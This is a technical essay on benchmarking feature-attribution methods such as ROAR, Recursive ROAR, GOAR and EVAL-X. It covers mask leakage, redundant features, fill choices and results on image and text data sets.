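The model's slope is 1 with respect to each of the first five numbers, whichever one holds the label. The gradient is correctly zero for the last five numbers, but it doesn't show which of the first five decided this example. Shah and colleagues proved that the same can happen in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, even though such a network could in principle adapt its gradient to each example. One of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest margin has an equally large gradient at every position that might hold the signal.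 In practice, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way, while adversarially trained ones had large gradients only at the informative number.

In this simplified case, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the right answer, because an input value equal to its baseline always gets a score of zero. But the null block of BlockMNIST isn't blank, and Integrated Gradients leaked there too. So did Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes.

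The occlusion result makes it harder to say that these methods are wrong. Occlusion measures the network's response directly, so if covering part of the null block changes the class score, the network does react to that block, though not enough to change its decision. The gradient may likewise accurately show where a small change would affect the score, which is different from showing which part of the image mattered. For example, a stroke drawn in the null block might look like part of a digit and so change the score. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that users take a bright area to be the part of the image that mattered, which is false for the null block.

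Experiments on BlockMNIST show that gradients can mark uninformative areas when the object's position varies, as it does in most photographs. If this leakage also happens on ImageNet, some highly ranked pixels will lie in places that matter only in other images, and deleting them would do little harm to the retrained model's accuracy. That could explain the bad scores on ImageNet, but the BlockMNIST results don't prove it.

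### Does ROAR prefer coarse maps?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper worried about another possible flaw, that ROAR might reward a map for how coarse or fine it is. One of them suggested making every method delete patches of the same size, as an alternative to testing Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM did well when others tested it, as the reviewers had predicted. Besides the results on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) found that deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the retrained network's score more than random deletion did. This held for maps from a full network and from two smaller networks trained to imitate it. The paper took this as confirmation that Grad-CAM reflects how a network decides. That conclusion needs a control in which the randomly deleted regions have a similar shape,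 because deleting even a randomly placed rectangle does far more damage than deleting scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by blurring maps before ranking the pixels. They used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a maximum filter, which replaces it with the highest score in a 3 × 3 square. Neither filter uses the image or the network. Across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels, the Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74, although some of the gains were small. Grad-CAM showed no clear change, because its maps are already smooth and a filter does little to them.

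They also measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m) = \sum_{i,j} |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the value of the mask in row $i$ and column $j$. Without added blurring, differences in roughness between the methods accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the data set and deletion level. Smoother masks went with better ROAR results. This correlation doesn't establish that smoothness caused the better results, since objects are compact and a method that finds them will produce a smooth mask.

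Song and colleagues' theoretical argument rests on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Processing a map without going back to the network can't add information about the network, so a better score after processing isn't evidence that the map contains more of that information. They give an example with two pixels, where the first equals the label and the second is unrelated to it. Suppose one network depends on the first pixel and another on the second, and a faithful method marks the right pixel for each. Deleting the marked pixel and retraining gives 50% accuracy for the first network and 100% for the second. If we replace both maps with one that always marks the first pixel, accuracy is 50% for both. The ROAR result improves even though the map no longer depends on the network.

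Some gains from blurring may be deserved, despite the inequality. The average of ten readings from a noisy thermometer contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually a better estimate of the temperature than any one of them. Gradient maps are also noisy, and averaging neighbouring scores may bring a ranking closer to the truth. Song and colleagues' results therefore don't separate the improvement due to less noise from the improvement due to deleting pixels in a pattern that scores better on the benchmark.

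Other results suggest that coarse maps help a method score well but don't guarantee the best score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, smoothing closed the small gap between InputIBA and Grad-CAM. But Srinivas and Fleuret, and separately Khakzar and colleagues, found methods that outscored Grad-CAM with more detailed maps.

Comparing two bird photo datasets gives a rough idea of how much the shape of the deleted area alone could explain. The table shows the share of accuracy lost when scattered random deletion is replaced by another kind of deletion covering the same total area. The middle column is for a randomly placed rectangle on CUB-200 (Song and colleagues), and the right column is for VarGrad with Guided Backprop on Birdsnap (Hooker and colleagues).

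| Share of pixels deleted | Random rectangle, CUB-200 | VarGrad with Guided Backprop, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 36% |
| 30% | 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 91% | 86% |

The two collections contain different numbers of species, and Song and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so small differences between the results aren't meaningful. At 90% deletion, a rectangle that ignores both the image and the network reduced accuracy about as much as VarGrad, one of the best attribution methods. At 10%, VarGrad reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the rectangle. VarGrad's success at low deletion levels is therefore much better evidence that it finds important pixels than the very low accuracies at 90%.

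## Can the retrained model read the answer from the pattern of deletions?

A retrained network is trained on altered images with their correct labels, so it can learn any link between a label and where pixels are missing. In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret called ROAR an imperfect benchmark partly for this reason, but they did not measure the effect.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example of mask leakage, which is information about the label carried by the pattern of deletions and not by the remaining pixels. The task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of an image. A good attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, and ROAR replaces them with the mean colour, leaving a hole where the object was. A new network can learn that a hole on the left means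 "left" and classify every image correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so a method that found exactly the right pixels gets a bad result.

### Separating the pixels from the holes

Rong and colleagues use information theory to separate the two sources. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the altered image, $M$ its mask and $Y$ the correct label. We can add up what the image and the mask together reveal about the label in two orders, starting with either one, and the totals must agree:

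$$I(M;Y) + I(\tilde{x};Y \mid M) = I(\tilde{x};Y) + I(M;Y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Moving one term to the other side gives their identity:

$$I(\tilde{x};Y) = I(\tilde{x};Y \mid M) + I(M;Y) - I(M;Y \mid \tilde{x})$$

The table explains each term and gives its value in bits for the left-or-right task, assuming both sides are equally common and the background is plain. The last column shows what would happen if the hole were repaired so well that nobody could find it.

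| Term | Meaning | Grey hole | Invisible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(\tilde{x};Y)$, the evaluation outcome | what the altered image reveals about the label | 1 | 0 |
| $I(\tilde{x};Y \mid M)$, the feature information | what the altered image adds once the mask is known | 0 | 0 |
| $I(M;Y)$, the mask information | what the mask reveals by itself | 1 | 1 |
| $I(M;Y \mid \tilde{x})$, the mitigator | what the mask adds once the altered image is known | 0 | 1 |

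With a grey hole, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough to identify the side every time. With an invisible repair, it is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the new network can't detect the mask, even though the mask still depends on the label. The mitigator is zero whenever the fill value is easy to recognise, so all the mask information counts towards the outcome.

ROAR measures accuracy, which is closely linked to information in bits. With two equally common classes, half a bit of information about the class puts the best possible accuracy between 75% and 89%.

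One limitation of the identity is that it counts anything the pixels and the mask both reveal as mask information. Suppose the object casts a shadow that the method doesn't mark. The remaining pixels now reveal the side by themselves, but the feature information is still zero because the mask already reveals it. In the measurements below, high mask information therefore means that a network could get the answer from the mask, but the remaining pixels may reveal it too.

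### A network that sees only the masks

Rong and colleagues measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods, using Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop each alone and inside SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the test images correctly, compared with about 85% for the same type of network on intact images.

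A likely reason is that attribution maps often trace the outline of the object, so the mask for a picture of a horse is roughly horse-shaped. The shape of the deleted region therefore restores some of the label information that was removed with the pixels.

In another test, a small network with three convolutional layers classified each pixel of an altered image as original or filled in. It made almost no mistakes when the fill value was the mean colour. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero in that case, and a retrained classifier can use nearly the whole mask.

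Rong and colleagues go too far in concluding that pixel values don't play an important role in the evaluation, because the remaining pixels may have carried much of the same information as the mask. Their figures also show that a network doesn't always use all the information available to it. When they ran ROAR on SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the retrained networks received both the holes and the remaining pixels, but didn't average more than 75.6% at any deletion level. An altered image contains at least as much information as its mask, so these networks must have missed some of what the mask-only network learned. The mask-only experiment is strong evidence that leakage can be large, but it doesn't measure how many points of a ROAR score come from leakage.

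Mask leakage also biases the comparison with random deletion. Random masks contain no information about the label, so only the networks retrained on the attribution method's deletions gain accuracy from leakage. This can make the method look worse than random deletion.

### Deleting "bad" from negative reviews

Madsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in text. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attribution method correctly marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review. The benchmark then replaces "bad" with a [MASK] token in negative reviews, but leaves it in positive ones such as "not bad at all". In the altered data, "bad" occurs only in positive reviews, so the retrained model can learn that the word indicates a positive review.

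Accuracy can even rise as the benchmark deletes more words. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and", which they suppose is slightly more common in positive reviews. A numerical version of their example could have 100 positive reviews, 100 negative reviews, and a model with no clue left except that word.

| | Before deleting "and" | After deleting "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews with "and" | 60 | 0 |
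| Negative reviews with "and" | 40 | 40 |
| Best rule | "and" means positive | "and" means negative |
| Correct answers | 60 + 60 = 120 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |

In one case, deleting the word "and" from 60 reviews raised accuracy by 10 points. The feature-importance method had marked "and" only where it supported the correct label, so the deletions correlated with the label more strongly than the word itself did.

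The leak is especially direct here because Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for the gold label, the correct answer in the data set, even when the model predicts something else. They do this because deleting the words that led a model to a wrong answer could improve its accuracy, so a test using attributions for the predicted label would partly measure how often the model was right. Hooker and colleagues computed attributions for the predicted label instead.

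*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when the gold label is used to select features, a fixed share of them can predict the label better than all of them. In an extreme, invented example, the label is the result of a coin toss and the input is two numbers unrelated to the coin, so no model can do better than 50%. An attribution method with access to the label marks the first number for heads and the second for tails. After deletion, a retrained model can get every answer right by checking which number is missing.

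When the method explains the predicted class, the mask can't contain more information about the label than the intact input did, because the prediction depends only on the input. The mask can still carry information from the deleted features back into the altered input, as in the left-or-right task, which needs no gold label.

In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues, accuracy rose mostly on bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks. The clearest case was Integrated Gradients applied to a language model called RoBERTa, on a task that requires combining three sentences. The method's overall score was −0.28, where random deletion scores zero, although the uncertainty was large. Madsen and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that real data sets were less affected. But accuracy rises only when leakage outweighs the loss of information. If leakage merely slows the fall in accuracy,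 the curve looks normal, so the lack of rises on real data is weak evidence against leakage.

### Explanations that encode the label

Leakage can be much worse when an attribution method learns to produce it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. The training rewards correct predictions and small selections, on the theory that if a few features are enough for a correct prediction, they must be the important ones.

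But the selector can classify the input itself and encode the label in the position it selects. For handwritten digits, it could pick one corner pixel for every 0, the pixel beside it for every 1, and so on. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this kind of training never needs to select more than one feature.

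Something close to this happened with L2X, one of the methods they tested, which reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST while selecting a single pixel per image. One pixel's value shows almost nothing about which digit is in the image, so nearly all of the information must have come from which pixel L2X selected.

Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining doesn't expose such codes, because the new network can learn them too. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains one evaluator network on inputs from which each feature is missing with a probability of one half, independently of the image. The gaps in this training data carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code from them. The table compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of the evaluator on the same selections from MNIST. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random gaps so that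 it can't learn a code.

| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The gap appears on medical images as well as toy ones. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

EVAL-X brings back some of the distribution shift that ROAR was meant to remove. During training, the evaluator is nearly always given about 400 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and almost never just one, so some of L2X's fall could come from unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues report that the evaluator performed much like separate models trained on each subset of features, which suggests that this effect was small where they could check it.

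### Can leakage make a bad method look good?

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage can make a method appear less faithful than it is, but claim that it can't make one appear more faithful. For ROAR with a visible fill value, the identity supports this claim. The mitigator is close to zero and mask information can't be negative, so leakage can only add to the information available to the retrained network. More information usually means higher accuracy, which makes the method appear less faithful.

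This makes a good ROAR result more trustworthy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random deletion in all of Hooker and colleagues' comparisons, and leakage can't explain that because it would have made both methods look worse.

The claim doesn't extend to comparisons between methods. Suppose the retrained model would reach 50% accuracy under either of two methods without leakage, but the first method's masks trace the object and raise its accuracy to 60%. The second method now looks 10 points better, even though the features it found are no more important.

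The claim also fails for keep-and-retrain, where high accuracy earns a method a good score. Rong and colleagues describe a method that ignores the image's content and deletes from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other. A new network can learn to predict the class from the position of the gap, so this useless method gets a perfect score. L2X's single pixel is a real example, since a new network trained on the selected pixels could learn the code just as L2X's own predictor did. Keep-and-retrain avoids the sign problem that Cai and colleagues describe, but leakage raises a method's score under it, whereas leakage lowers the score under ROAR.

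### Filling the holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the holes hard to find. They call it noisy linear imputation. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in G_p} x_q$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of four pixels directly above, below and beside pixel $p$, and $G_p$ is the set of its four diagonal neighbours. The direct neighbours get twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. If some neighbours are missing too, the procedure writes one such equation for every missing pixel and solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings.

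This works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. In a sky that brightens evenly from left to right, the equations restore the missing pixels exactly, apart from the noise. They can't restore an eye that was entirely deleted, and they fill a large hole with a blurry patch.

The small hole-finding network made many more mistakes on images filled this way. To see how this affected the benchmark, Rong and colleagues retrained after deleting the most relevant pixels first, which is ROAR, and after deleting the least relevant first, which is keep-and-retrain. They ranked the eight methods under each order and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this without retraining, and with a third kind of fill from a generative network trained to produce realistic content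 for the holes.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, original network | Food 101, retrained | Food 101, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Neighbours plus noise | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Generative network | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

When deleted pixels in CIFAR-10 images were filled with the mean colour, a method's rank under ROAR did not predict its rank under keep-and-retrain. SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients versions under ROAR and the best under keep-and-retrain. With neighbour filling, it was the best under both, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. At 30% deletion, switching from the mean colour to neighbour filling lowered its retrained accuracy under ROAR from 75.62% to 67.28% but barely changed its accuracy under keep-and-retrain.

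This order is very different from Hooker and colleagues' results on larger photographs, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far ahead and SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was near the bottom. The images and networks also differ, so the fill may not explain the whole reversal. But the reversal is a good reason not to treat those rankings as settled.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two orders. Several figures in the table make this less certain. Agreement on CIFAR-10 rose almost as much without retraining, from 0.01 to 0.58, even though the original network could not have learned what the holes mean. Something other than leakage must have changed there, most likely that the altered images looked less strange, and this may have helped the retrained networks too. The generative network hid the holes best, but agreement with retraining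 reached only 0.32. It sometimes added features that were not in the picture, such as new markings on a dog, which may have caused new problems.

On Food 101, neighbour filling improved agreement when the model was retrained, but only to 0.26. Without retraining, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves were very close on this data set, so small differences could change the methods' ranking.

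High agreement between the two orders also doesn't prove that a ranking is right. The orders measure different abilities, and a method can be good at finding unimportant pixels without being good at finding the most important ones. Rong and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

Hiding which pixels were deleted can also lower accuracy by more than the lost information accounts for. Suppose two pixels are both white in every cat picture and black in every dog picture, and each has a 50% chance of deletion. With a grey fill, a network has to guess only when both are missing, so it is right 87.5% of the time. If the fill is black or white at random, the network can't tell original pixels from filled ones, and its accuracy drops to 75%. The same pixels survive in both cases, so the extra loss comes from the misleading fill, and under ROAR it would make a method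 look better. Neighbour filling is less misleading because it copies the surroundings instead of choosing at random.

Two later studies found problems that neighbour filling did not fix. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with it, and blurring the attribution maps still improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with a Gaussian filter and 76 of 81 with a maximum filter. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used neighbour filling with retraining on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attribution methods still did worse than the random control. Visible holes therefore can't be the only reason for poor ROAR scores. ROAD, a test that skips retraining, is also based on neighbour filling.

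### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park and colleagues propose a different kind of removal. They mainly object that ROAR deletes each pixel entirely or not at all. In an artificial data set with 64 numbers per example, every number was close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A single remaining number was enough to identify the class, so ROAR gave the same result for the correct attribution and for versions with heavy noise added.

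GOAR treats the attribution map as a direction and moves the whole image the opposite way:

1. Compute the attribution $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Subtract it, at a chosen strength, to get $x - v$.
3. Add a little random noise, then use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones, to clean up the result.
4. Train a new classifier on the cleaned images and record which ones it gets wrong.
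5. Repeat at greater strengths, counting every image that the classifier has got wrong at least once.

The third step is meant to prevent leakage. Subtracting an attribution leaves a faint pattern in the image, which a new network can learn to recognise. When Park and colleagues left out the cleaning, every attribution method scored worse than a random direction, and the retrained networks' attribution maps showed grid-like patterns unlike those of the original network. With the cleaning, the methods beat the random direction and differed clearly from one another. Leakage can therefore arise from any alteration that depends on the attribution and that the new network can detect, not only from grey holes.

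Park and colleagues also compared GOAR with a benchmark called OpenXAI, which uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as the right answer. Across three data sets and six measures of agreement, GOAR's results had the highest correlation with OpenXAI's in 17 of 18 cases. On census data, for example, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with OpenXAI's measure of how well methods found the top features, compared with −0.75 for ROAR's.

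However, this comparison favours GOAR, because GOAR tests how good an attribution is as a direction, and the coefficients of a logistic regression give the direction in which a small step changes the model's output fastest. A method can do well on that test and still rank individual pixels badly. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them.

Step 5 uses a cumulative count because moving an image too far can make the classes easy to separate again. But an image that counts as wrong once keeps counting as wrong, so the curve can't show the rise in accuracy that revealed leakage to Madsen and colleagues.

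GOAR also depends on how well the diffusion model works, and the model may fail to remove broad, smooth patterns that the attribution leaves behind. Cleaning all of CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on a single graphics card.

### A fill that doesn't match the method's baseline

Replacing the mean colour with something less visible raises another difficulty, because many attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, already use a baseline to represent missing pixels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that this baseline is usually zero, and that layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input can also be seen as implicitly using a zero baseline.

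Neighbour filling can conflict with the choice of baseline in both directions. Suppose a white dog has one black spot that identifies its breed. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the spot a score of zero, as it does every black pixel, but neighbour filling would turn the spot white and destroy the clue. In the same photograph, a bright sky may get high scores because it is far from black, but neighbour filling would restore most of it, and deleting it would do no harm. A defender of Integrated Gradients could reply that its scores are correct relative to a black baseline, but the test measures the effect of replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours.

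*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the fill can change which method scores best in deletion tests without retraining. Depending on the fill, the best method for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could be the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion or RISE (which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output). The paper proposes that a good fill removes information without taking the image outside the range the network can handle. It concludes that the fill should depend on the network but not on the image, which rules out filling from neighbouring pixels.

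Retraining weakens part of this objection to neighbour filling. Apart from the noise, the fill is calculated entirely from the mask and the remaining pixels, so it can't give the new network any information that those didn't already contain. The mismatch with the method's baseline remains, because the baseline affects the ranking before retraining. Using that baseline as the fill would remove the mismatch, but if the baseline is flat black or grey, the holes would be easy to find again.

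## What happens when several features carry the same information?

Even if the deletions reveal nothing about the label, a retrained model can compensate for a deleted feature by using another that carries the same information. This overlap, called redundancy, can make a correct attribution look worthless under ROAR.

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative relies on "great" and makes little use of "liked". A faithful attribution method gives "great" the highest score. ROAR masks that word, but the retrained model can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. In their example, "movie" has the second-highest score, so ROAR masks it next and still leaves "liked" in place. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the method gets no credit for finding the word that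 the original model used.

### What a feature adds to the others

Let $D$ be the deleted features and $R$ the remaining ones. Leaving aside anything the mask reveals, the information lost through deletion is

$$I(D,R;Y) - I(R;Y) = I(D;Y \mid R)$$

The right-hand side is the information about the label that the deleted features add once the others are known. If $R$ contains an exact copy of $D$, this is zero, however much $D$ reveals by itself. A partial copy reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. For example, a pixel whose value indicates the correct animal in 90% of cat and dog pictures carries 0.53 bits about the label. A second such pixel, whose errors are independent of the first's, also carries 0.53 bits, but the two together carry only 0.74. Deleting one of them therefore loses 0.21 bits, less than half of what it carries alone.

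Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so much of the information is redundant. Hooker and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet pictures still reached 45.40% accuracy after random deletion of 99% of the pixels. When an image contains several copies of a clue, deletion is less likely to remove them all. If there are $c$ interchangeable copies and random deletion removes each one independently with probability $t$, then a share $t^c$ of the images lose every copy. At 90% deletion, that share is 90% with one copy but only 35% with ten.

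One NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper saw it as a strength of ROAR that a retrained model will find and use any redundant information left behind. That makes sense if the aim is to find all the evidence for a label in the data. But a method meant to explain one model need not mark features that the model does not use.

A flat ROAR curve is therefore inconclusive. The sharp drop that Hooker and colleagues expected at higher deletion levels appears only if all examples lose their last copy of the information at about the same level. Some reviews contain one telling word and others contain twenty, so average accuracy over many reviews may fall gradually instead.

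Redundancy can also involve combinations of features. The CERN data in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* include each electron's momentum in three directions, its total momentum across the beam ($p_t$) and an angle ($\phi$). These measurements are related by

$$p_t^2 = p_x^2 + p_y^2, \qquad p_x = p_t\cos\phi$$

No other column is a copy of $p_x$, but a model that loses $p_x$ can recalculate it from $p_t$ and $\phi$. When the researchers ran ROAR, removing features in order of signed score did nearly as much damage as removing them in order of magnitude, although they had included the signed ranking as a control that should have done less. This result is consistent with both of the researchers' explanations for their nearly straight curves (redundant columns and poor rankings), so it can't show which is right.

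### Models that ignore some of their inputs

Redundancy is most damaging when the original model does not use one of the copies. Random deletion can then beat a perfect ranking. The clearest case is a decision stump, a model that compares a single feature with a threshold.

Suppose a table has ten columns and two equally common classes. Columns A and B are identical, and either one predicts the class with 90% accuracy. The other eight are noise. The original model, a decision stump, uses A, so a perfect attribution method ranks A first and gives every other column a score of zero.

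ROAR deletes A from every row, and the new stump switches to B and is still right 90% of the time. Random deletion removes one column from each row, so A is missing from a tenth of the rows. A new stump can use only one column, and whether it picks A or B, it has to guess in those rows. Its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 86\%$$

Random deletion lowered accuracy more than deleting features in the order of the perfect ranking did. Hooker and colleagues' exception for models that ignore some inputs handles this by first blanking out the unused columns. Deleting A then leaves the new stump with nothing to use, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while random deletion still leaves accuracy at 86%.

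Two reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper found the exception confusing when applied to L1 regularisation. One asked whether L1 regularisation, which acts on weights, counts as feature selection. It can in a linear model, because each feature has one weight and drops out when that weight reaches zero. In a neural network, a pixel feeds into many units and drops out only if every path from it to the output is cut.

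The problem also arises when a model uses a feature slightly rather than ignoring it completely. If a network relies a hundred times more on one copy of a feature than on the other, some irrelevant features may affect its output more than the less-used copy does. A faithful ranking then places that copy near the bottom, so ROAR removes it only after almost everything else. Blanking out the features with zero weight can't fix this, because no feature has zero weight.

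### Recomputing the ranking after each deletion

Madsen and colleagues' remedy, Recursive ROAR, lets the attribution method look again after each deletion:

1. Train a model on the intact texts and compute an attribution score for every token.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in every training and test text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute the attributions again, using the new model and the masked texts.
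5. Mask the next 10%, leave the earlier masks in place, and return to step 3.

If $f_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds, $x^{(k)}$ is a text at that point and $M_k$ is the set of tokens already masked, each round adds

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \mathrm{top}_{10\%}\, g\big(f_k, x^{(k)}\big)$$

where $g$ is the attribution method and the new tokens come from those still visible.

In the film review, the model trained without "great" has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now gives "liked" the highest score, and the next round masks it. The same thing happens with the stump, where the first round deletes A, the new stump uses B, and the second round deletes B. Accuracy is then 50%, compared with 82% after random deletion of two columns per row. Repeating the rounds can also undo some of the class leakage in text, because a faithful method will mark a word that has become a clue to the opposite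 class.

Madsen and colleagues argue that this lets them count a method as unfaithful if it fails to beat random deletion, whereas with plain ROAR the question would stay open. That conclusion is a little too strong, since they accept that leakage can still make a faithful method look bad.

Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, which has 16 features, four of them informative. Hooker and colleagues had deleted the features in orders fixed in advance, so their experiment didn't test how attribution methods handle redundancy. Madsen and colleagues instead used the weights of a linear model as the attribution scores. The Recursive ROAR curve was identical to the curve for the correct order, while plain ROAR gave a worse result.

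The three-feature version of these data shows how recomputing can help. The first two features contain signal and shared noise, and the third contains only the noise. The best linear rule is almost exactly $x_1 - x_3$, so ranking the features by weight size gives $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$. Plain ROAR deletes them in that order. Recursive ROAR also deletes $x_1$ first, but then fits a new model to $x_2$ and $x_3$. The new rule is close to $x_2 - x_3$, and the weight on $x_2$ is about 1% larger in magnitude than the weight on $x_3$, so recursive ROAR deletes $x_2$ next.

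| Features deleted | Plain ROAR | Accuracy | Recursive ROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 70% | $x_1$ | 70% |
| 2 | $x_1$, $x_3$ | 53% | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 50% |

Recursive ROAR removes both informative features before the uninformative one, which is the correct order if importance means information about the label. But that order poorly describes the original model, which relied heavily on $x_3$ and hardly at all on $x_2$. The match on the 16-feature data is therefore good evidence that recomputing helps find redundant information, but it doesn't show that the resulting order reflects what the original model did.

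### A single score for the curve

Madsen and colleagues' summary score, the relative area between curves (RACU), divides a method's lead over random masking by the largest possible lead. They join the measured points with straight lines, so the area between the curves over each interval is the interval's width times the average of the gaps at its two ends.

Here is an invented example with three measurements.

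| Tokens masked | Random | Method | Random minus method | Random minus final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 80 | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{0.5\cdot\frac{0+15}{2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{15+0}{2}}{0.5\cdot\frac{30+20}{2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{20+0}{2}} = \frac{7.5}{17.5} \approx 43\%$$

Madsen and colleagues describe the score as unaffected by the step size, which would let researchers compare results measured at different intervals. This holds only if the curves are nearly straight between the measured points. Suppose a further measurement at 25% had given 86 for random masking and 66 for the method. The score would rise from 43% to 60%, because the original three measurements did not capture an early drop. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, the largest fall tended to come in the first 10% or 20% of tokens, which suggests that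 the methods rank the most important tokens well and the rest less reliably.

The score also becomes unstable when masking has little effect. If a model does almost as well with every token masked as with none, the score's denominator is close to zero, so small chance differences change it greatly.

### Results on eight text data sets

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to two kinds of model, with five training runs for each result. The first was a BiLSTM with attention, which processes a text in both directions and then takes a weighted average of its internal representations of the words. The second was a pre-trained RoBERTa model, which they fine-tuned.

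They compared the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and the attention weights the BiLSTM uses for its average. They left attention out for RoBERTa because it has many sets of attention weights and no standard way to combine them into one score per token.

The data sets were film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (Diabetes and Anemia), sentence pairs (SNLI) and three artificial question-answering tasks (bAbI). Each cell below shows the RACU score for the BiLSTM, then for RoBERTa, in percent.

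| Data set | Attention | Gradient | Input × Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 / – | 1.0 / 18.2 | 0.8 / 8.8 | 4.9 / 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 / – | 57.4 / 57.9 | 33.7 / 53.4 | 11.4 / 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 / – | 3.1 / 25.4 | 28.4 / 16.9 | 32.5 / 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 / – | 18.7 / 50.7 | −10.7 / 41.0 | −13.9 / 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 / – | 7.6 / 26.1 | 28.0 / 18.6 | 37.8 / 32.9 |
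| bAbI-1 | 66.5 / – | 66.1 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 52.1 | 59.1 / 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 / – | 66.3 / 57.8 | 66.7 / 48.1 | 34.6 / 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 / – | 73.0 / 34.0 | 53.9 / 22.4 | 25.9 / −27.9 |

Most methods beat random masking. In 48 of the 56 combinations, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero. This is very different from Hooker and colleagues' results on photographs, where the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than chance. Both the type of data and the procedure changed, so the table alone can't show which caused the difference.

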